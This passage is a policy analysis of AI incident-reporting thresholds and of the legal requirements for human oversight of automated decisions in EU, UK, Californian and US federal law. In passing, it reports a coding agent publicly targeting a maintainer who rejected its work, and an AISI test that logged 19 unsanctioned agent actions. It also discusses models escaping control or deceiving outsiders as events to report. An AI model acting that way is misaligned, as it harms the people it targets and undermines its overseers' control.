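| Researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk without severe harm |
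| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| An army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI did not help to cause the attack |

AISI's July test came too late to be included in this exercise. It most resembles the coding agent's campaign against a maintainer, so the framework would probably have produced an alert, which is more than either law requires.

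Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover particular risks and to test particular steps, such as the military exclusion, and then applied their own criteria to them. A different ten could easily have split two, two and six. The researchers had no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation, so the results don't measure how often the framework gets the answer right. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They also didn't run all ten cases through the EU and Californian definitions, so the results don't measure how many incidents those laws miss.

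Two of the results seem to rest more on judgement than on the written criteria. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm were severe enough to escalate when they assessed each as a pattern, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining those scores. Most people would agree that the harm was severe, but someone else following the criteria might have discarded both cases.

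The ricin case shows why the order of the questions matters. The framework treats AI help with such weapons as urgent enough to escalate before any harm occurs. But its first question is whether AI was involved, and the case apparently went no further because nobody had confirmed that it was. For a suspected weapon, a better default would be to send an alert while investigators check whether AI was involved.

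### Four ways to miss an incident

The more useful part of the study is its list of four faults in reporting rules. The list depends less on the choice of cases, since anyone can check the faults against the laws.

If developers report only confirmed harm, they can miss serious incidents. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights have been stolen, and never learn what happens next. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Early reports are valuable because there is still time to prevent further harm. The World Health Organization, for example, requires countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new kinds of influenza that infect people.

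SB 53 comes closest to this in its deception category, the only one of its four that doesn't require harm. For stolen weights, the definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues instead quote a broader version, from SB 53's whistleblower protections, that also covers property damage.

Another fault is judging events one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might score level 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches level 4 or 5. SB 53's limits apply to "a single incident". If a model carried out 20 separate cyberattacks that did $60 million of damage each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. By contrast, rules made under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require financial firms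 to combine technology failures that share a root cause.

The third fault is a legal term that nobody can test in time. To apply the AI Act's fundamental-rights category, a developer would have to list every relevant duty in EU law, decide what breaches each one, and identify how each breach would appear in its own data, all within 15 days at most. SB 53's numerical thresholds are much easier to check, but they don't cover moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

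DORA's limits fall between these extremes. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, they include:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

A breach affecting 10,000 users would exceed the first limit at any firm with fewer than 100,000 users. The percentage limit covers a small firm whose failure affects most of its customers, while the fixed number covers a large firm even if only a small share of its customers are affected. AI rules could easily use the same method, but the figures would need to change because a trivial fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could affect more than 100,000 of them.

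The last fault is treating continuing harm as an event. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no single cause to investigate and no start date from which to count a 15-day deadline. If the law treats it as an incident anyway, the company is in a permanent state of emergency, and the regulator soon learns nothing from the reports.

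### Tolerance limits

Gomez and colleagues propose handling continuing harm the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it compares its losses with a baseline and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, continuing harm from AI would trigger a report only if its rate, severity or distribution changed abnormally.

Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, and 0.07% of them, or 490,000 people, show signs of a mental health crisis. The developer must report if the rate stays at least 20% above that baseline for two weeks, which means at least 0.084% of users, or 588,000 people. If a new model pushes the rate to 0.1%, or 700,000 people, and it stays there for two weeks, the developer must report it.

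Before anyone could set sensible limits with this method, developers would have to agree on categories and then monitor the rates continuously. OpenAI measures risk factors for a mental health crisis, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", roughly the chance that a conversation weakens someone's hold on their own beliefs and choices. A regulator can't add or compare the two. Developers have also published only occasional snapshots of these rates so far.

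A tolerance based only on the rate can also miss a lot of harm. If the chatbot's users doubled to 1.4 billion and the rate stayed the same, 980,000 people would be affected, but the tolerance would not be exceeded. A slow rise in the rate could also go unnoticed. If the developer reset the baseline every quarter and the rate rose by 5% each time, it would nearly double in three and a half years without exceeding the tolerance.

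Regulators could prevent both problems by using a fixed baseline year and adding a limit on the total number of people affected. The Bank of England asks financial firms to define when a disruption becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues also include fixed thresholds for particular harms among their possible triggers. Someone other than the developer should set these figures, because a developer that chooses its own baseline can make almost any rate look normal.

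### Too many reports

The main argument against broader reporting triggers is that regulators would receive too many reports. The European Commission says its focus on serious incidents filters out reports that "do not require any action or awareness". California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is a real cost. Suppose 20 dangerous incidents happen in a year, and an agency has enough staff to investigate 100 reports.

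| Rule | Reports received | Dangerous incidents reported | Dangerous incidents investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Broad trigger, staff choose reports at random | 1,000 | 18 | About 2 |
| Broad trigger, staff can spot two-thirds of the dangerous ones from a short form | 1,000 | 18 | 12 |

A broad reporting trigger works much better than a narrow one if the agency can sort the reports, but worse if it can't. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the work of reporting and sorting. A developer could send a brief notice first and a full account only if officials ask for it. Less urgent events could go into periodic summaries, and the agency could stop requiring reports of a particular kind of event once it understood that kind well.

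The number of reports also depends on how many companies have to file them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will cover hiring software, credit scoring and much else, so the Commission has good reason to worry about volume. Volume is much less of a concern for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them. Grouping related events would reduce the number of reports further. For example, the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted in its July test all came from one evaluation and would fit in one report.

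California also requires very little in each report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report would take a developer an afternoon, and a California Assembly (2025) analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Such a small burden makes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries hard to justify, because the case for a high threshold is stronger when the reporting duty is heavy.

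Reports from developers will still miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's optional.

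California could start with a short list of events that frontier developers must always report: theft of a model's weights, a model escaping its developer's control, and a model attacking or deceiving outsiders without instructions to do so. Developers would have to report these events even without proof of harm or intent. If a developer couldn't establish within 15 days whether an event was on the list, it would have to report it, following the same logic as OpenAI's internal alert rule. The list would have covered both the Hugging Face break-in and the July test. If a developer had to report such events often, the events themselves would be a much more serious problem than the work of reporting them.

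## When a human must take part in a decision: European and Californian law

Incident reports reach the authorities after an AI system has done something wrong. Lawmakers also try to prevent bad decisions by requiring a person to take part. Such a law has to specify when a person must take part and what they must do for their involvement to count. These questions are easy to confuse because a company can often avoid the rules on automated decisions altogether by adding a person.

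*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles of human review. Review can determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and therefore which rules apply. It can also be a legal duty. For example, a council might have an officer decide every benefit claim and so avoid the stricter rules for solely automated decisions, or it might let software decide and have an officer review the decision if the claimant objects.

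### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's highest court treats it as a ban, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected. A company may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review on request takes far fewer staff than having a person decide every case, but it helps only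 people who know enough to object.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result. Under this guidance, a company can't escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. A reviewer counts only if he or she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

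An inspector can learn from this what to ask for but not how to measure it. Suppose reviewers correct two of a lender's 1,000 automated refusals. They caught half of the errors if four refusals were wrong, but only 2% if 100 were. The inspector can't tell from the number of changes alone whether reviewers are approving refusals with little scrutiny or carefully reviewing very good software.

### When a credit score is the decision

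The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered another way to avoid Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

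Accepting that argument would have left OQ without an explanation from anyone. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her this information, and the lender generally wouldn't have had it.

The CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and software alone had calculated this one. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 bans unless an exception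 applies.

This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a loan officer at the end of an automated process. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the agency that produced it has to comply.

The court did not define "strongly". A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so other courts will need their own evidence of this. A lender that refuses 97% of low-scoring applicants fits the phrase "almost all cases", but one that refuses 70% may not.

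Even a refusal rate of 97% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, since officers might have refused the same people anyway. A lender could test this by hiding the score from some officers at random. If officers who see the score refuse 97% of low-scoring applicants and officers who don't see it refuse 62%, seeing the score raises the refusal rate by 35 percentage points. A regulator could then set a cutoff, say 20 points, above which a lender would count as drawing strongly on the score.

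The ruling also makes an agency's duties depend on what its customers do. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another, much as New York City's hiring law may or may not cover a piece of software depending on the employer. The agency may not know how each bank uses its scores, so a safer default would be to treat every score as a decision until the lender provides evidence that it isn't.

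### The UK leaves "meaningful" open

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with new rules, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how much of the decision comes from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or health. If an employee checks an applicant's passport and a score determines everything else, profiling accounts for nearly all of the decision, and the employee's part is probably not meaningful.

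The Act also changed when a human must take part in a decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Companies may now generally let software make significant decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

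The definition of "meaningful" therefore determines who gets these safeguards. An applicant whom software rejected can demand that a person look at the case, but these provisions give no such right if an employee was meaningfully involved in the rejection, even if the employee was wrong. LOTI notes that other duties of review and transparency often still apply, particularly in the public sector.

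The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases that do or don't count. This is a reasonable way to regulate fast-changing technology, and it resembles the delegation that Hart described for industrial safety. Until then, companies have to rely on the regulator's interpretation. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May and intends the guidance to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

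Companies appear to need the help, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The timing condition is easy to check and excludes a common arrangement, in which a recruiter reviews rejections after the software has emailed them. That recruiter can correct mistakes but did not take part in the decisions.

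The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have stepped in but never looked at it. Secrecy and speed may justify a lighter duty for the intelligence services, but if a company adopted the same test, almost any process could pass it.

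### California's three conditions

California's regulator wrote the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that a business uses for significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using such technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human.

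Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the central definition. Technology falls under the rules if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses its output "to make a decision without human involvement". For human involvement, a reviewer must meet all of these conditions:

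- know how to interpret and use the output
- review the output and other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The table applies this test to five invented reviewers at a company that screens prospective tenants.

| Reviewer | Knows how to use the score? | Reviews the score and other information? | Can change the result? | Human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
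| A trained agent who reads each file and can accept anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager who reads each file but doesn't know what the score measures | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trained agent who sees only the score | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A trained agent who reads each file but can't depart from the score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A trained agent who reads each file, can accept anyone and has never changed a result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

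California's test is a big improvement on the bare word "meaningful", because an inspector can check a training record, look at the reviewer's screen and ask who has permission to change a result. Its weak point, shown in the last row, is that it covers only what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do. The European guidance also covers whether they have any real influence on the result.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains how the agency narrowed its rules. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which could have included a score that a competent reviewer relied on heavily. After public comments, the agency limited the definition to uses without human involvement, which it considered riskier. It said this would simplify implementation and bring California's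 rules closer to those of other jurisdictions, and that it might revisit the definition later.

The narrower wording gives businesses a good reason to train their reviewers and let them overrule the software. The National Law Review notes that a business with sufficient human involvement avoids the compliance work altogether. But applicants then lose the notice and the opt-out because of a reviewer they will probably never meet, which is fair only if reviewers catch mistakes.

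### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so a company can't avoid its duties under the Act by adding a human reviewer. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

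Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
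- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It would allow an employer's software to reject 5,000 applicants while an overseer watched a dashboard, ready to stop the system. But the employer would probably have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody had taken part in the individual rejections. Organisations in the EU therefore need to check both laws.

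The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out wanted people in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the most exact requirement in the article, and "separately" is its most important word. Suppose a system at a railway station produces 100 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they see.

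| Arrangement | False matches that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 |
| Two reviewers who judge independently | 1 |
| Two reviewers, the second of whom copies the first half the time | 5.5 |

The last figure is 100 × 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). An organisation that shows the second reviewer the first one's verdict could lose about half the benefit of the extra check. Even when the second check works, it lowers the share of true matches that are confirmed. If each reviewer correctly confirms 95% of true matches, the two together confirm only about 90%.

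EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a significant gap because authorities in these areas are the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can put an innocent person in detention.

Article 14 is among the postponed high-risk duties, so it will not apply until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but sets no deadline. Companies need those guidelines because the article lists abilities without specifying how to test for them. The requirement that reviewers be able to "remain aware of" automation bias is particularly hard to apply, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it.

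The next table compares the standards for reviewers under each set of rules. The UK column follows the advice in Chambers because the UK Act doesn't list any requirements for reviewers.

| | European guidance on Article 22 | UK | California | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the reviewer know? | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Not specified | How to interpret and use the output | What the system can and can't do, how to interpret its output, and the danger of automation bias |
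| What must the reviewer examine? | All relevant data | Not specified, though involvement must be active and genuine | The output and other relevant information | How the system operates, including anomalies |
| What must the reviewer be able to change? | The decision | The outcome, before it takes effect | The decision | The output, whether to use the system, and whether it keeps running |

Nothing in the table measures whether reviewers find errors. The drafters of these rules assumed that a person with the right knowledge, information and authority will find them.

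### Professionals who overruled the software

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, questioned that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to provide evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

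The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a large experiment on the question. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes how Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals took part in the summer of 2023, and the centre published its full report in 2025.

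The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. As a stand-in for repaying a loan, each also received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. A "generic" system took account of gender and nationality, while a "fair" system ignored both. The generic system favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

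Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide alone or with one of the systems, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done. They also told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Group | Participants | Effect of an applicant's gender on choices |
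|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women |
| Fair AI | 474 | No longer favoured women |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men |

Despite the warning, participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. The generic system also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices equally in all three groups.

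Blind trust in the software did not cause these results. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. This comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because the researchers did not test its accuracy on a separate set of applicants.

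So a biased system made people more biased even when they often overruled it. Overruling it helps only if reviewers choose the right recommendations to overrule. Suppose an employer chooses 100 times between a man and a woman who are equally good candidates.

| The software recommends | The reviewer overrules | Recommendations overruled | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 men, 20 women | Nothing | 0 | 80 |
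| 80 men, 20 women | A fifth of recommendations, at random | 20 | 68 |
| 80 men, 20 women | Only the 30 recommendations of men that were due to bias | 30 | 50 |
| 50 men, 50 women | A fifth of the recommendations of women | 10 | 60 |

In the second row, the reviewer often disagreed with the software, but men still got more than two-thirds of the jobs. In the last row, the reviewer introduced a bias that the software didn't have. A policy that used the override rate as a proxy for meaningful involvement would miss both problems.

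The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and better guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. An employer could comply with every rule in the previous section's table without providing this feedback or guidance.

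The experiment has important limits. Participants made 12 quick choices online, had no training as overseers and never met the applicants. Interviewees questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The systems graded each characteristic, whereas a modern AI model can argue for its recommendation in fluent prose, which may persuade people more or give them more to check. The study is strong evidence against assuming that an ordinary professional will correct a biased system, but it can't show how well a trained overseer would do.

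There is also little other evidence to compare it with. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment software, write that experiments comparing the fairness of people, AI and people using AI are still scarce.

### Errors that a reviewer can see

Human oversight works in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes human operators taking over when a self-driving car was getting into danger, child welfare experts correcting an algorithm's mistaken advice, and millions of people spotting factual errors by chatbots. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

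In each successful case, the reviewer could compare the output with something else. The driver can see the road, the chatbot's user may already know the right answer, and child welfare staff probably had information about a family that the algorithm lacked. But participants in the European experiment had only the six characteristics that the generic system had also used, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had chosen well.

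Bias is especially hard to see in individual cases. Suppose a tool should be indifferent to gender but recommends the man in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. A reviewer who checks 12 of these pairs would typically see it recommend about seven men. A fair tool would recommend seven or more men 39% of the time, so even an attentive reviewer would have no good reason to suspect bias. In 1,000 pairs, the biased tool would recommend about 600 men. The chance of a fair tool recommending at least that many is less than one in a billion, so a statistician who looks at all the decisions together can detect a bias that the individual reviewers could not.

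Reviewers also need enough time, since comparing a recommendation with other evidence takes longer than reading a score. The examples of successful oversight don't show how much time is enough, and the amount surely differs between a chatbot's error about a capital city and a disputed loan application. A company would have to measure it for its own reviewers.

These differences suggest that individual reviewers should look for errors that the evidence in a file can reveal, such as a misread income or a missing qualification, while someone else monitors the pattern of results for bias, including bias that the reviewers introduce. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's full report, similarly recommends guidelines on when to overrule the software, a way for reviewers to justify doing so, and systems that monitor the combined decisions. It also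 says that Article 14 requires "further operationalization".

A company could test a reviewer by adding old files with deliberate errors to their ordinary work and counting how many errors they catch. For instance, human involvement might count as meaningful only if the reviewer catches at least 80% of the planted errors. The test needs enough planted errors to show whether the reviewer meets that threshold. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so it may be below 80%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range is about 85% to 94%, which is entirely above the threshold.

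This would fill the gap in California's test, because an agent who never changes a genuine result could still show that he or she notices mistakes. But companies would be tempted to plant easy errors, since a company whose reviewers passed would avoid the rules on automated decisions. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors and base them on mistakes the software has made.

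## How US federal agencies define high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers scope, testing and human oversight for the government's own AI in a single memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It took effect on 3 April 2025 and replaced a 2024 memo from the Biden administration. M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's list of memos up to 24 June 2026 includes no amendment or replacement, and the government's personnel office still treated it as binding in late August. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its risk practices.

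### The "principal basis" test

Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. A use qualifies if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
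- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

This list is so broad that most disputes are about the meaning of "principal basis", which OMB doesn't define. The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that one decision can have several. New York City's hiring law is narrower. If a hiring decision gives an automated score 33% of the weight and an interview 34%, the score falls outside that law but could well be a principal basis.

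OMB also wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid the definition merely by adding a reviewer. But under a footnote, AI can play a part in a sensitive process without qualifying as high-impact, as long as its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. Agencies therefore have to judge when an output has enough influence to count as a principal basis, and OMB gives them no way to measure that influence.

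### Fifteen presumed uses

OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, robots that could seriously injure people, biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of visa and asylum applicants, decisions on benefits and loans, and federal hiring and firing. When OMB was drafting the 2024 memo, the research institute Data & Society (2023) supported this approach because the list consisted of systems that had already caused harm.

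To rebut the presumption, an agency official writes down why the use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer doesn't have to approve the finding but can reverse it at any time. OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks, though the agency must publish a summary.

This is a good default, since the precautions apply until someone gives a written reason why they shouldn't. But the wording is flawed, because the presumption covers AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, it applies only after the agency has conceded that the AI is a principal basis, which is usually the point in dispute. In practice, agencies have presumed a use is high-impact if it falls into one of the categories, which is the more sensible reading.

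### Seven practices and no numbers

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What an inspector could check | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Whether the agency ran tests and planned how to reduce the risks | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |
| Impact assessment | Whether it has all seven required parts, including an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person accepting the risk | How much harm is acceptable and how often to update the assessment |
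| Monitoring | Whether the agency has a process for it | How often to check, and what is "feasible" |
| Trained operators | Whether training takes place periodically | What is "sufficient", and how long the period is |
| Human oversight and intervention | Whether a fail-safe exists | What oversight is "suitable", and whether a fail-safe is "practicable" |
| Appeal | Whether people can get a human review | What is "timely", and when an appeal is "appropriate" |
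| Feedback from users and the public | Whether people have a way to give it | When it is "appropriate" |

The impact assessment comes closest to a measurable condition because an inspector can check whether all its parts are there. But an agency could find that its fraud detector wrongly flags 30% of honest claimants, record the figure, have an official sign the assessment and keep using the detector. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can comment on the assessment but not block it.

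Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a memo that covers both robots and translation software, since no single pass mark would suit both. OMB could still have required each agency to set its own pass mark before testing. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a field for whether the agency has tested a system, but none for how well the system did.

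### Waivers, pilots and shutdown

Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and "must safely discontinue" any high-impact use that falls short. Many AI policies set neither a fixed deadline nor a firm consequence for non-compliance.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

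Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are "of limited scale and duration". The memo gives no maximum number of people or months. Agencies should still apply the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt out of a pilot where possible.

An agency that considers the practices burdensome has a good reason to find that a use isn't high-impact instead of asking for a waiver. Such a finding removes all seven practices and doesn't expire, while a waiver removes only the practices it names and needs renewing every year.

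### What changed from 2024

The 2024 memo had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The Trump administration merged them into one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The "principal basis" test was already in the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI, which Just Security quotes as requiring the output to be "a principal basis for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity".

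The new definition omits the phrase about a specific individual or entity, so it could cover some uses that the old one left out. For example, software that decides which neighbourhoods get more police patrols doesn't concern anyone in particular, but it can significantly affect the rights of the people who live there.

Other changes could exclude uses that were previously covered. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, safety-impacting AI included AI that could affect the climate or environment. The 2025 definition mentions neither, so AI that helps manage a wildlife habitat might no longer qualify unless it also affects people's health or safety. The list of presumed uses also no longer includes election infrastructure or the copying of a person's likeness. Both used to be covered unless an official argued otherwise. They could still meet the general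 definition, but an official now has to make the case for including them.

### What the agencies reported

Most agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies classed 12% of those uses as high-impact, compared with about 16% classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024.

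The fall doesn't prove that agencies became more lenient. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it included research, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share for 2025 would be about 14%.

Agencies rebutted the presumption for 110 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that many argued the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Waivers are very rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver.

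FedScoop also asked 28 agencies in April whether they had met the deadline. These were some of the results:

| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed the monitoring protocols and independent review as unfinished |
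| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

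Veterans Affairs had far more to do than most agencies, so its record suggests the deadline was realistic. But all of these accounts come from the agencies themselves. Agencies must also publish compliance plans every two years, which describe what they intend to do.

Outside audits have mostly dealt with the more basic problem of agencies not listing their AI systems. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, although the law required them. An auditor can't check whether an agency has classified its systems correctly until the agency lists them.

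### Mobile Fortify

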